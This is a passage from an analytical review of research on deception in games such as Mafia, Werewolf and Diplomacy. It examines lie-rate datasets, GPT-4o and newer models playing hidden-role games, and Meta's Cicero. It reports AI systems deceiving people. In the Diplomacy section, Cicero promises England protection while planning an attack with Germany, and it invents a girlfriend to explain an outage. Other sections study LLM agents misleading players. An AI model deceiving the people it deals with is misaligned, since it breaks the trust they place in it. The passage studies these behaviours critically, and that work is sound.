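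| Dataset | What makes a text "deceptive" | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | The writer marked the message as a lie | 5.1% |
| Product and service reviews | A detection system linked it to a manipulation campaign | 14.1% |
| Mafia forum games | The game gave the player a deceptive role | 23.1% |
| Opinion essays from the US and India | The writer argued against their own view | 50% |
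| Hotel reviews | A crowdworker wrote it for the researchers | 50% |
| Book reviews (2014) | It matched predefined signs of a fake | 50% |
| Bluff the Listener, a radio game | The panellist's story was invented | 66.7% |
| Box of Lies | The words did not accurately describe the object | 79.8% |

The Diplomacy share is slightly higher than the 4.9% in *Should I Trust You?* because Velutharambath and Klinger count 887 lies instead of 842.

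They define deception as intentionally causing another person to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. By this definition, many of the "deceptive" texts are doubtful cases. The essay writers argued against their own views because researchers asked them to, and the researchers knew which essays were insincere. The crowdworkers' hotel reviews were meant to sound authentic, but the truthful reviews came from sites such as TripAdvisor, so a program may learn to tell paid writers from hotel guests instead of lies from truths. Language was one of the criteria for labeling the 2014 book reviews as fake, so they aren't independent evidence of how fake reviews differ in language.

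The texts also range from single sentences of about nine words to everything a Mafia player wrote in a game, which averages about 4,700 words. Exactly half of the texts are deceptive in seven of the 14 datasets, and an eighth, of court testimony, is split 61 to 60. Across the whole collection, 17.9% of the texts are deceptive, but this figure mostly reflects the dataset of product and service reviews, which contains 72% of the texts.

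It is sometimes unclear which texts are truthful and which are deceptive, because Velutharambath and Klinger's descriptions contradict their table. They write that the Boulder Lies and Truth Corpus, a set of reviews, has 451 truthful texts and that the rest are fake or deceptive, but their table lists 451 deceptive texts and 1,041 truthful ones, so the deceptive share is either 30% or 70%. They describe Bluff the Listener as having two true stories and one false one, but their table lists twice as many false stories as true ones.

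Velutharambath and Klinger also found that programs trained to detect deception in one dataset did poorly on the others, especially across domains. This would be expected if the datasets label different things. For example, a program trained to recognise deceptive essays written on request is unlikely to recognise a false promise to Austria in Diplomacy.

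## What can games that assign the liars show?

Dmitry Davidoff devised Mafia, also known as Werewolf, in 1986. Each player gets a secret role. A small group, the mafiosi (or werewolves), know who their teammates are and secretly work against the rest. The ordinary players, called townsfolk, bystanders or villagers, know only their own role. Each night the mafia agree on a player to kill, and each day the survivors talk and vote someone out. The ordinary players win by voting out every mafioso, and the mafia usually win once they make up half of the survivors. Many versions add special roles, such as a seer who can check one player's side each night.

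In Mafia, a mafioso has to pass as an ordinary player, so researchers know who was trying to deceive without asking anyone. Roles are assigned at random, so any consistent difference between the two sides must come from the role. In Diplomacy, by contrast, if a few players tell many of the lies, a program may learn to recognise how those people write instead of how people write when they lie. However, the rules of Mafia fix the number of deceivers, as in To Tell the Truth, so the game can't show how many people would choose to deceive.

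### Why is a role label not a lie label?

*Putting the Con in Context* (Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero, 2022) presents a collection of online Mafia games and points out that deceptive players may tell the truth and honest players may not. In one game, a mafioso announced a vote against Bianca because "she's so casual with life and death". The suspicion was fake, since mafiosi know who the bystanders are, but the plan to vote against her may well have been sincere. Labeling messages by the player's role marks this whole message as deceptive, as well as everything else a mafioso writes, even "hello".

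Ordinary players can also bluff. A villager might hint that he is the seer so that the wolves kill him instead of the real seer. He is lying to help the honest side, but his lie is labeled truthful because of his role.

In *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) labelled individual statements in One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of the game with a single night. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare each statement with what the speaker knew at that moment. The speaker's knowledge matters because one role, the Robber, can take another player's card during the night, so a player may sincerely claim a role he no longer has.

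In 40 sessions played mostly by novices, 18.9% of the 53 statements players made about their own roles were false. Most talk made no claim that could be checked. The false statements across all categories total 41, but some may be counted twice because an utterance can belong to several categories, so at most 5% of the 819 utterances were false.

A role label, which counts every message from a mafioso as deceptive, would mark 36% of the messages in the games that Ibraheem and colleagues collected (770 of 2,162). The two games differ, and the 770 may include private messages between mafiosi at night, but neither difference is likely to explain a sevenfold gap.

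The statement labels have problems too. Among experienced players on YouTube, 28.6% of role claims were false. In a larger follow-up, Kang and colleagues found 51.6%. The first figure comes from only 42 claims, but the difference is too big to be mostly chance, so the choice of utterances or the labelling probably changed. In the follow-up, human checkers disagreed with the model's labels on 3.4% of a sample from the novices' games. That error rate is not small when at most 5% of utterances are false. The published figures also don't separate werewolves from villagers, so they can't show how often villagers bluffed.

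For *Development of a Chinese werewolf deception database* (2023), Yang, You and colleagues filmed students and recovering drug users playing Werewolf. Three coders labelled a clip as lying if what the player said did not fit his assigned identity. The database has 470 deceptive and 511 honest clips, with some of both from each of the 84 players the researchers kept. Players may have had different roles in different games, so this doesn't prove that villagers lied. The coders also chose which moments to turn into clips, so the 48% of clips labelled deceptive is not a lie rate.

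### Forum players and paid recruits

The largest human collection comes from Mafiascum, an internet forum where a single game day usually lasts two weeks. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (de Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018) contains 9,676 documents from 685 games. Each document contains one player's posts from one game and has a single label, mafia or not. Documents average 3,940 words; Velutharambath and Klinger report a higher figure, probably because they also count punctuation marks. De Ruiter and Kachergis removed each player's last 24 hours of posts because players who have been voted out have no reason to keep pretending.

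Even with this much text, the roles are hard to tell apart. Given one mafia document and one from an ordinary player, their best program ranked the mafia document as more suspicious 59% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. For documents of at least 5,000 words, it did so 65% of the time. (Their abstract says 68%, which matches only the documents of 5,000 to 8,999 words.)

A program can also identify roles without detecting any deception. On another site, Epicmafia, players with special roles often do best by announcing them immediately, but a mafioso who made the same claim would usually face a challenge. A program that spotted unchallenged claims could clear some townsfolk without learning anything about how liars write. De Ruiter and Kachergis chose a type of game in which this rarely happens.

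Ibraheem and colleagues recruited 460 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed 44 games with 421 players. Most games had two mafiosi and seven or eight bystanders. Players had two and a half minutes to talk each day, and the mafia had one minute each night. Everyone received $2.50 for completing the task, plus pay for time spent waiting, and the paper mentions no bonus for winning.

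Of the 334 recruits who played bystanders, 69 never wrote a message, compared with three of the 87 mafiosi. The mafia won about twice as often as the bystanders. Ibraheem and colleagues' two better programs each picked ten suspects from the 39 players who had spoken in five test games. About five of the ten were mafiosi, compared with the two or three expected from random picks. Each program's accuracy was 74%, the same as if it had called everyone a bystander.

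### GPT-4o agents against human players

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) used these human games as a baseline for language models. They ran 35 games among ten agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, two of them mafiosi. Each agent repeatedly decided whether to send a message or wait, which is closer to how people chat than the turn-taking in most earlier studies of this kind.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, then predicted the two mafiosi from transcripts with the roles removed. It did the same for 28 of the 44 human games. Kao and colleagues dropped the other 16 because people had not voted or had run into technical problems. They treat everything a mafioso says as a lie and take a low detection rate as a sign of good deception.

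The detector read each game several times, first up to the end of day one, then up to the end of day two, and so on. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Transcript up to | At least one mafioso named, LLM games | At least one mafioso named, human games | Both named, LLM games | Both named, human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31.4%) | 13 of 28 (46.4%) | 0 of 35 (0%) | 3 of 28 (10.7%) |
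| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51.4%) | 16 of 28 (57.1%) | 3 of 35 (8.6%) | 3 of 28 (10.7%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (68.8%) | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 4 of 32 (12.5%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (77.8%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 2 of 9 (22.2%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| All readings | 52.3% | 58.6% | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people regardless of the day. Their own figures contradict this for day four, when the detector did better on the LLM games by both measures. They also write that the detector consistently beat chance, but it did worse than random guessing on day one of the LLM games.

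The day-four reversal is weak evidence in the other direction because it rests on 17 unusual games. By day four of a ten-player game, three players have been voted out and three killed, which leaves four. If both mafiosi were still alive, they would already have won, so the players in these games had already voted out one of them.

### Do these results show that models deceive better?

The overall difference of 6.4 percentage points is small enough to be luck. Even if all 198 readings were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 20 points in the models' favour to about 8 points in the human players' favour. The true uncertainty is larger, because the readings come from only 35 games in one group and 28 in the other, and a game's day-three transcript contains its day-one and day-two transcripts. On day two, the last day that includes every game, the two groups would have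 tied at 57.1% if the detector had named a mafioso in two more of the LLM games. Kao and colleagues report no significance test.

The chance levels are also too simple. They assume that the detector picks from all players, including those killed at night, but the mafia never kill their own, so a sensible guesser would rule out the night's victims. With *n* remaining candidates, two of them mafiosi, two random guesses include at least one mafioso with probability

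1 − (*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Random guessing would name at least one mafioso 37.8% of the time with ten candidates but 52.4% with seven. The LLM games began with a day, but the human games appear to have begun with a night, judging by Ibraheem and colleagues' instructions. If so, the human transcripts contain one more victim at every stage. On that basis, random guessing would succeed in about 43% of the LLM readings and 51% of the human ones. The detector beat these levels by about 10 points on the LLM games and 8 points on the human games, which slightly reverses the original result. This calculation is rough, because it uses the average number of players and assumes that the transcripts show who died each night. But it shows that a difference in the rules could account for the whole gap.

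Silent players could also have made the human games easier for the detector. Nearly all the recruits who never wrote were bystanders, so the detector could have narrowed its suspects by ignoring them, without detecting any deception. Some of the silent players may have been in the games that Kao and colleagues dropped, so the size of this effect is unclear.

The transcripts also differ in length. The agents' messages averaged 110 words and the humans' six. The LLM games had more messages too, so they averaged about 29,500 words, compared with about 430 for the human games. Kao and colleagues consider whether the long transcripts overwhelmed the detector, and argue against this because it did better on later days, when it had more to read. But later days also add votes and deaths, and the games that last longest are those in which the players have already caught someone. A better check would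 be to shorten the agents' messages, or limit them to about six words during play, and see whether the detector's accuracy changes. More text could also have helped the detector, so the difference in length makes the comparison unreliable, and it is unclear which side it favours.

OpenAI made both the players and the detector, GPT-4 Turbo. The detector may be better or worse at finding suspicious behaviour in text that resembles its own than in strangers' hurried messages. With only one detector, we can't separate the effect of this resemblance from the players' skill. Detectors from other companies or human readers would help.

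The detector's accuracy also depends on more than how well the mafiosi lie. In one LLM game the mafiosi were Stevie and River, but the detector named River and Ronny, a bystander, on the grounds that Ronny was defensive and seemed to be trying to redirect suspicion. Kao and colleagues take the mistake as a sign that the mafia agents blended in, but it could equally mean that the bystander sounded guilty. All ten agents run on the same model and write in much the same way, so they may be hard to tell apart whatever their roles, whereas ten people who have never met will differ more.

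The human baseline is weak. The paid Mechanical Turk recruits had a few minutes to talk and, with no bonus for winning, little reason to deceive well. Kang and colleagues' experienced players made false claims about their roles more often than the novices, which suggests that the choice of people affects the baseline. The Diplomacy players were enthusiasts who had months of practice and a month to play each game. A model that hides better than the Mechanical Turk recruits may still hide worse than the Diplomacy players would.

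GPT-4o also dates from 2024 and is several generations behind the models now in use. Newer models may be better at hiding a role, detecting one, or both, so the result would be weak evidence about them even if the comparison were sound.

### What changes when a model plays the wolf?

In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They analysed 5,404 public utterances from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf. Each 12-player game had three ordinary wolves, a "wolf king", four ordinary villagers and four special roles on the villagers' side, such as the seer.

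Special roles make simple comparisons misleading, because a seer has inspections to report and a villager doesn't. A program trained to tell wolves (including the wolf king) from villagers was right 88.1% of the time. A similar program, trained to tell the special roles on the villagers' side from ordinary villagers, was right 89.8% of the time, even though both groups are honest by role. High accuracy at separating roles is therefore not evidence that a program has learned to detect deception.

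Cui and colleagues therefore compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, and adjusted for the model and the length of each utterance. The platform's 240-character limit also kept differences in length far smaller than in the Mafia comparison. Wolves used slightly more words expressing certainty and slightly more expressing uncertainty. Their apparent greater use of emotional language came almost entirely from one word, *tai* ("too"). One wolf used it to argue about evidence rather than to express emotion, calling two matching inspection reports "too much of a coincidence". Removing *tai* from the word list reduced the difference from 0.139 matches per 100 words to 0.002.

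Three human raters, who didn't know the roles, scored 392 of the utterances. They rated the wolves as more emotional, more self-focused, more likely to over-explain when defending themselves and more eager to appear trustworthy. Five language models, given a few labelled examples, classified a speaker's side from a single utterance. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time on a set that was half wolves.

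None of this measures lying, because Cui and colleagues did not check whether any utterance was true. As they put it, "A wolf may state facts, and a villager may be mistaken". Wolves also know more than villagers and want a different outcome, and either difference could change how they talk. In a further test, the researchers gave six models the same preceding conversation and told them that they were either villagers or wolves. The wolves used more words of certainty, but the instructions changed their goal as well as their identity, so the test can't separate the effects of the two. Other researchers have had Werewolf agents label their own statements, which at least distinguishes a wolf's lies from its true statements.

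Cui and colleagues also decline to attribute their findings specifically to language models, because they have no games of people playing under the same rules. Human wolves may over-explain and profess their honesty just as much. Yang and colleagues' films show people playing a similar game in Chinese, but the players spoke aloud, without the platform's character limit, and the coders selected clips to study facial expressions. A proper baseline would need people to play on the same platform with the same roles, and preferably to mark which of their own statements were lies.

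## What happened when people and an AI played Diplomacy together?

Wongkamjan and colleagues came close to such a baseline in Diplomacy. They had people and Cicero, Meta's 2022 AI system, play in the same games under the same rules, and the people marked their own lies.

Cicero had already beaten people who didn't know it was a bot. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes 40 games it played in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% of its 82 opponents. Meta's team revealed that it was a bot only after the research was over, and no message during play showed that anyone had noticed. The team also claimed that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

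### What did "largely honest" mean?

Cicero combines a planner, which chooses moves, with a fairly small language model, which writes messages. For each message, the planner supplies an "intent", made up of the orders Cicero currently plans to give and those it seeks from the recipient. The language model then writes a message to fit that intent. In this design, a message is honest if what it says about Cicero's moves matches Cicero's current plan.

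To train the language model, Meta needed human messages paired with the plans behind them. The orders people gave were unreliable evidence of those plans, because some of them had been lying. So the team inferred the plans with a second model, which it trained only on turns that looked truthful. To select those turns, the team scored each one by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was to follow, and dropped the 5% with the highest scores. That 5% is similar to the lie rate in the 2020 corpus, but it is a cut-off, not an estimate of how often people lie.

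The design leaves several ways for Cicero to mislead people:

- The language model doesn't always follow the plan. Experts judged 117 of 126 test messages consistent with it. A filter for messages that contradict the plan caught 65% of them in another test.
- The plan changes. The planner recalculates it whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays the latest version, so a promise can be honest when Cicero makes it and false by the time orders are due.
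- The planner chooses Cicero's moves only for the current turn. What Cicero says about later turns draws on a model that imitates people.
- The intents cover only moves, so they place no limit on what Cicero says about anything else.

Cicero could also withhold information, which can be deceptive even though it isn't lying. Another filter blocked messages that would make its planned move less effective, such as a warning to the player it was about to attack. Andrew Goff, an expert player on Meta's team, defended this approach in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. He said that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, and that it learned not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly.

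Another member of the team, Mike Lewis, claimed that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched Meta's game records and argued that this was false. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that this can't be explained as a change of plan, because Cicero approached England only after planning the betrayal with Germany.

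The LessWrong post *We need to talk about Cicero* points out that Cicero could technically have changed its mind before each message, so that every message matched its plan at the time. The post calls this an absurd way to think about deception, because an intention that lasts for only one message is hardly an intention. England would have been equally misled whether or not Cicero's plan changed. The transcripts can't show whether it did, but a log of Cicero's intents could.

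Other cases don't depend on Cicero's planned moves. After its servers failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false, and its intents could not have prevented it.

Park and colleagues looked for examples of deception, so they show that Cicero deceived people but not how often, or whether it did so more often than the people it played against.

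### Twenty-four games with an announced bot

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games, each with two to four people, and Cicero played the remaining countries. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 per game. A typical game had 14 movement turns, with ten minutes of negotiation in each, and took about three hours, whereas a game in the 2020 corpus could take a month.

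The researchers told the players in advance that they would face a bot, but not which countries it controlled. During the game, players guessed whether each opponent was human. They marked each message they sent as truth, lie or neutral, and each message they received as truth or lie.

These labels use a broader definition of deception than the 2020 ones, which should raise the lie rate. But the 2020 players had to choose between truth and lie, while these players could also mark a doubtful message as neutral, which could lower the rate. The published totals don't include the number of messages marked as neutral.

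Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its strength seems to lie mostly in tactics, so these wins don't show that it was good at deceiving people. The researchers also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. The messages were ordinary English, statements about moves only, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message gained a copy only about 0.2 supply centres more than random ones did, and that difference could be chance. Playing France instead of Russia made a difference of 2.8 centres. These games had no human players, though, so they don't show how much Cicero gained from talking to people.

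### Promises instead of labels

Cicero didn't label its messages, so it has no sender-labelled lie rate to compare with the human one. Its logged intents can't replace those labels, because the system wrote its messages to match the intents, and the intents cover only moves. The researchers therefore compared what each player, human or Cicero, promised with what that player then did.

First, human annotators labeled 8,878 pieces of text from the 2020 corpus with any moves each one described. About half described none, and most of the rest left out details such as which unit would move. The researchers used these annotations to train a parser, a program that turns a sentence into a formal description of the moves it mentions. A promise the parser finds counts as broken if the promised order *a* is not among the player's final orders *A* (*a* ∉ *A*). Agreeing to someone else's proposal also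 counts as a promise.

In one game, Germany told England that he would try to move to the English Channel and that this might help England hold London. England replied, "Yeah I am holding London", and marked the message as truthful. The promised order *a* was for the army in London to hold. England's final orders *A* sent that army to Edinburgh instead, so *a* ∉ *A* and England broke the commitment.

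The parser can misread a promise. The player controlling Italy once said he would retreat from Serbia if another player dislodged him, but the parser recorded a promise to move to Serbia. Experts agreed with only about half of the parser's detections, so the raw rates need correcting.

The test also misses many lies about relationships, because they don't promise a particular move. When Cicero, as Turkey, proposed an alliance, the human playing Italy answered "Of course!" and said he was open to working together against Austria. He was deceiving Turkey, but he hadn't committed to any specific move. The test also looks back only one message, so it can miss an agreement that players reach over a longer conversation.

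Experts reading the messages missed most of the players' lies too. In a sample of 1,611 messages that people sent, the senders marked 75 as lies and the experts marked 16, but both marked only three of the same messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that the players' labels aren't always correct, because players marked some promises as truthful and then broke them. But a player who means a promise and later changes his mind has labelled it correctly, as England may have done in the case of London. The 72 lies that only the senders marked are a bigger problem for the method, because they show that other people can detect few of the messages players regard as lies.

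Across all the games, people marked 318 messages as lies, and the parser found 98 broken commitments in their messages. Cicero's broken-commitment rate should therefore be compared only with the human broken-commitment rate. Comparing it with the human lie rate would make Cicero look several times more honest just because the two rates were measured differently.

### More suspicion, fewer broken promises

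The table gives the raw counts, with each rate as a share of the messages sent in that direction.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Sender-labelled lies | Suspected lies | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (5.3%) | No labels | 63 (1.2%) |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | No labels | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.76%) |
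| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | No labels | No labels | 77 (0.58%) |

People suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as each other's, although Cicero broke commitments to them about half as often per message. The parser found Cicero breaking a commitment in 53 messages, and even if people had suspected every one, those messages would account for only 5% of their 1,005 suspicions.

One explanation is that Cicero's messages often made little sense. In Lee (2024), *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, the study's co-author Jonathan May says that Cicero's messages over the course of a game are "garbage" and don't reflect what it is doing. A player who reads two contradictory messages may reasonably mark one as a lie, even if the contradiction was a language model's error. May's description can be true even though Cicero rarely broke commitments, because a vague or irrelevant message doesn't commit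 it to any particular move.

The players may also have distrusted Cicero because they knew that a bot was in the game, or because it kept taking their territory. In the survey after the games, players agreed in 45% of responses that the human players had communicated transparently, and in 17% that the AI players had. Some of their suspicions may have been right, since Cicero could deceive people in ways the parser can't detect. Players still believed about 86% of Cicero's messages, so truth bias persisted even when the sender might be a machine.

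People also followed Cicero's suggestions less often than they followed each other's. The researchers recorded each player's planned moves before negotiation and counted a suggestion as successful if the player adopted a suggested move that wasn't in the original plan. People's suggestions to each other succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions to people. The difference could be due to distrust of Cicero or to Cicero making worse suggestions.

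Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, partly because it sent more messages (about 205 per seat, compared with about 107 for people). Greetings and repetition lower the rate per message without making the sender more reliable. People received more broken commitments from Cicero than from each other (53 against 35), because most of their opponents were copies of Cicero.

The gap narrows when broken commitments are counted per relationship instead of per message. The 69 people played in 24 games, with two to four people in each. That makes 132 to 152 pairs in which one person wrote to another, and 262 to 282 in which Cicero wrote to a person. People broke 0.23 to 0.27 commitments per pair, and Cicero broke 0.19 to 0.20. On this measure, people broke commitments about 1.1 to 1.4 times as often as Cicero, instead of twice as often. The counts are so small that this difference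 could easily be due to chance.

### How much more did people lie to Cicero?

Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7% of the 7,395 messages people sent were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people. People told Cicero about six times as many lies as they told each other, but they also sent it more than twice as many messages, so the difference in lies per message was smaller.

For example, a player who sends 70 messages to Cicero and 30 to people, and lies in 10% of each, tells seven lies to Cicero and three to people. Dividing each count by his 100 total messages gives 7% and 3%, although he lies to both at the same rate.

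Lies made up 5.3% of the messages Cicero received (273 of 5,151) and 2.0% of the messages people received (45 of 2,276). People therefore lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often per message, although the raw count of lies was about six times as high. The two message counts add up to 7,427, which is 32 more than the published total, but removing 32 messages from either group would barely change these rates.

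The remaining difference would be too large to be chance if all messages were independent, but messages from the same player aren't. With only 45 lies between people, one or two frequent liars could change the 2.0% considerably. The researchers don't publish the number of lies per player.

The 2.0% is also less than half the 4.9% in the 2020 corpus, where all the players were human. The neutral option and the shorter games may have lowered the rate. People may also have had more reason to be honest with each other when a stronger opponent controlled most of the board. Because these all changed at once, the drop can't be attributed to Cicero's presence.

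By their own labels, people lied more to Cicero than to other people, but they broke slightly fewer commitments to it per message (1.2%, compared with 1.5% to people). That small difference could be chance. Their extra lies to Cicero may have been mostly about things other than moves, such as when Italy welcomed an alliance he didn't want.

### Did people catch each other's lies?

Receivers suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages between people and caught five of the 45 lies. If they had picked 162 messages at random, they would have caught about three lies on average (162 × 45 / 2,276) and five or more about one time in five, so the result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

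The researchers give the success rate as 0.2%, but this divides the five caught lies by all the messages. Players caught 11% of the lies, and 3% of their suspicions were right. In the 2020 test games, players caught 20% of the lies, and 25% of their suspicions were right. Suspicions were less accurate partly because lies were rarer, but players also suspected 7.0% of truthful messages, compared with 5.5% in 2020. Knowing that a bot was in the game may have made them warier of everyone. Because there were only 45 lies, the true share that players catch could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%, so these games don't show that people had become worse at catching lies.

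Nobody labelled Cicero's lies, so how well people could detect them is unknown. In *Should I Trust You?*, much of the same team later used Cicero to help detect human lies. Their program uses Cicero's estimates of how well each player will do to flag offers that look too good to be true.

### Why lie more to a machine?

People cheat more when they report to a machine, even when a person would be no more likely to catch them. In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018), participants flipped a coin ten times at home and earned two Swiss francs for each success they reported. Honest reports would average 50% successes. Participants claimed about 54% when reporting to a person by voice call and about 62% when using an online form. The researchers estimated cheating rates of 7.6% and 23.4%, respectively, by dividing the excess over 50% by the largest possible excess.

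Two further versions of the experiment separated the effect of reporting to a machine from the effect of the means of communication. Participants who typed their results to a person in a chat claimed 55.9%, close to the figure for those who spoke to a person. Participants who reported to an automated system that used the experimenters' recorded voices claimed 60.1%, close to the figure for those who used the form. The presence of a person therefore seems to have mattered more than the voice.

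Maréchal and colleagues attribute this to concern about what others think. Participants reported a suspiciously high number of successes, eight or more, almost three times as often to a machine as to a person, but they reported six or seven about equally often to both. A Diplomacy player may likewise find it less embarrassing to deceive a program than someone they know from Discord.

The coin experiment is only partly comparable to Diplomacy. Its machine only recorded the reports, and cheating took money from the experimenters in every version. In Diplomacy, the player deceives Cicero itself, as an opponent, and may think that lying to it harms nobody. The coin experiment can't test that possibility.

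Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge. This belief has some basis, because Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero doesn't consider how its messages will affect a relationship over the rest of the game. But it uses past conversation and recent moves to predict what a player will do, so it could still respond to a betrayal. The survey had no question about why players lied, so this explanation remains a guess.

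Players might also exploit an opponent that keeps its word. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* calls Cicero almost entirely honest and argues that honesty is a weakness once opponents know a player will never betray them. But the people in these 24 games suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as they suspected each other's, so they don't seem to have considered it unusually trustworthy.

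People may have lied to Cicero more because it was strong rather than because it was a machine. It won most of the games, and players have good reason to deceive whoever is ahead. They may also have joined forces against the bot. In an earlier experiment by Meta's researchers, in which players couldn't talk, several people said they had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. Meta gave this as one reason for keeping Cicero's identity secret in 2022.

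An explanation based on Cicero being a machine works only if players knew, or at least suspected, which opponents were Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues write that people could reliably identify Cicero, with an average F-score of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 at the end. But most opponents were Cicero, so a player who called every opponent a bot would also have scored well. If the score measures how well players found Cicero, that player would score 0.91 in a game with two people, 0.80 with three and 0.67 with four. The average over all 69 seats would be between 0.76 and 0.81, about the same as the players' final score.

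The F-scores alone therefore don't show that people could tell Cicero from a human player. People were more suspicious of Cicero and lied to it more often, but they may have been reacting to odd messages or strong play. Lee writes that people lied more to Cicero once they recognised it as an AI, but the published rates only compare lies told to different recipients, not lies told before and after recognition. A better test would randomly tell players that an opponent was a person or a bot, regardless of which it was, and compare how often they lied in each case.

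## How are lie rates measured for language models in games?

Cicero had a planner that recorded its intended moves. General-purpose language models have no separate planner, so researchers need another way to tell whether a model lied. Some ask the model itself. Others have a second model look for broken promises, or compare what the model announced with what it then did. These methods produce rates from 0% to nearly 100%, and few of them have a close human counterpart.

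### Asking the model whether it was lying

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the design of the Diplomacy corpus. Its 100 games of Werewolf each had four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor, all played by language models that the paper doesn't name. After each public statement, the speaker privately marked it as deceptive or not and, if it was deceptive, classified it as omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players privately marked whether they thought the statement was deceptive and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

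The paper gives several incompatible rates for these self-labels:

| Part of the paper | What it counts | Share marked deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Werewolves' turns | 31% |
| General results | All statements | 69.4% |
| Breakdown by role | 235 of 324 statements | 72.5% |
| Breakdown by type of deception | 284 of 710 statements | 40.0% |

The paper also gives a total of 7,320 statements. Games averaged 32.4 statements, so 324 statements would come from ten games, not 100. Discrepancies this large make WOLF more useful as a design than as a source of a lie rate.

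The breakdown by role raises doubts about the self-labels. Werewolves marked 76% of their statements as deceptive, seers 74%, villagers 71% and doctors 69%. Werewolves had instructions to mislead the others and villagers had instructions to be transparent, yet the two roles marked almost the same share of their statements as deceptive.

Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or cautious omissions. Omissions make up 45% of the deceptive statements and fabrications only 10%. Fabrications are 3.9% of all statements, and their similarity to the 4.9% of messages that Diplomacy players marked as lies is a coincidence, because those players could also mark half-truths and empty flattery.

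### What is a model's self-label worth?

A Diplomacy player who marks a message as a lie is reporting what he intended when he wrote it. He may report it wrongly, but he usually has some access to that intention. A model's self-label is more text, generated after the statement it labels. The label may describe whatever led the model to make the statement, or it may only be a plausible answer to a question about deception. Giving the model four kinds of deception to choose from may also encourage it to find one that fits. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that asking agents to assess themselves may change how they behave.

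Researchers could check some of the labels against the game program, which stores each player's role and the result of each inspection. For example, a werewolf who claims to be a villager is making a false statement, and so is a seer who misreports an inspection. The labels would deserve more trust if speakers nearly always marked such statements as deceptive and rarely marked plainly true ones that way. The paper reports no such test, but its logs are public, so others could run one.

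Passing this test would not show that the labels work for feigned friendship or misleading questions, which can't be checked against any fact in the game. The human labels can't be checked in these cases either. But in Diplomacy, receivers were 3.7 times as likely to suspect a message its sender had marked as a lie as one marked truthful, so the human labels at least reflect something other players can partly detect.

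### Do the other agents notice?

Listeners' accusations in WOLF correspond to the suspected lies in Diplomacy. WOLF reports that about 72% of these accusations were right and describes the listeners as cautious but accurate. However, speakers had labeled about 72% of the judged statements as deceptive themselves, so a listener who accused at random would have had about the same precision.

The published counts show slightly better detection than the paper's summary of them. Listeners caught 702 of 1,228 deceptive statements (a recall of 57%) and wrongly suspected 213 of 483 truthful ones (44%). Their precision was 77%, but they were only 1.3 times as likely to suspect a deceptive statement as a truthful one. Their *d*′ was about 0.3, the same as for the human judges in To Tell the Truth and well below the 0.8 of the Diplomacy receivers.

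These agents showed no truth bias. They called 53% of statements deceptive, while the Diplomacy receivers suspected 7% of messages. The setting may explain much of the difference, since a villager in Werewolf knows that someone is deceiving him and has to find out who. Human Werewolf players' judgements of each statement would be a better comparison, but the human Werewolf and Mafia collections don't record them.

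The breakdown by type shows the opposite pattern from the counts. Listeners flagged 51% of the statements that speakers had marked as truthful but only 40% of the fabrications. The paper nevertheless concludes that listeners notice fabrications more reliably than subtler deception.

### Checking promises against orders

*Democratizing Diplomacy* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than players' own labels, to judge whether a player kept its promises. One instance of GPT-4o identifies promises in the player's messages. If it finds several candidates, the researchers keep the one it is most confident about. A second instance compares that promise with the player's next orders.

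The researchers measured four models this way, each playing France in eight games. They sorted the promises into four types. Defence covers non-aggression pacts, neutrality means staying out of a conflict, offence means a joint attack, and support means backing another player's units. The table shows the share of promises each model broke:

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | All promises |
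|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
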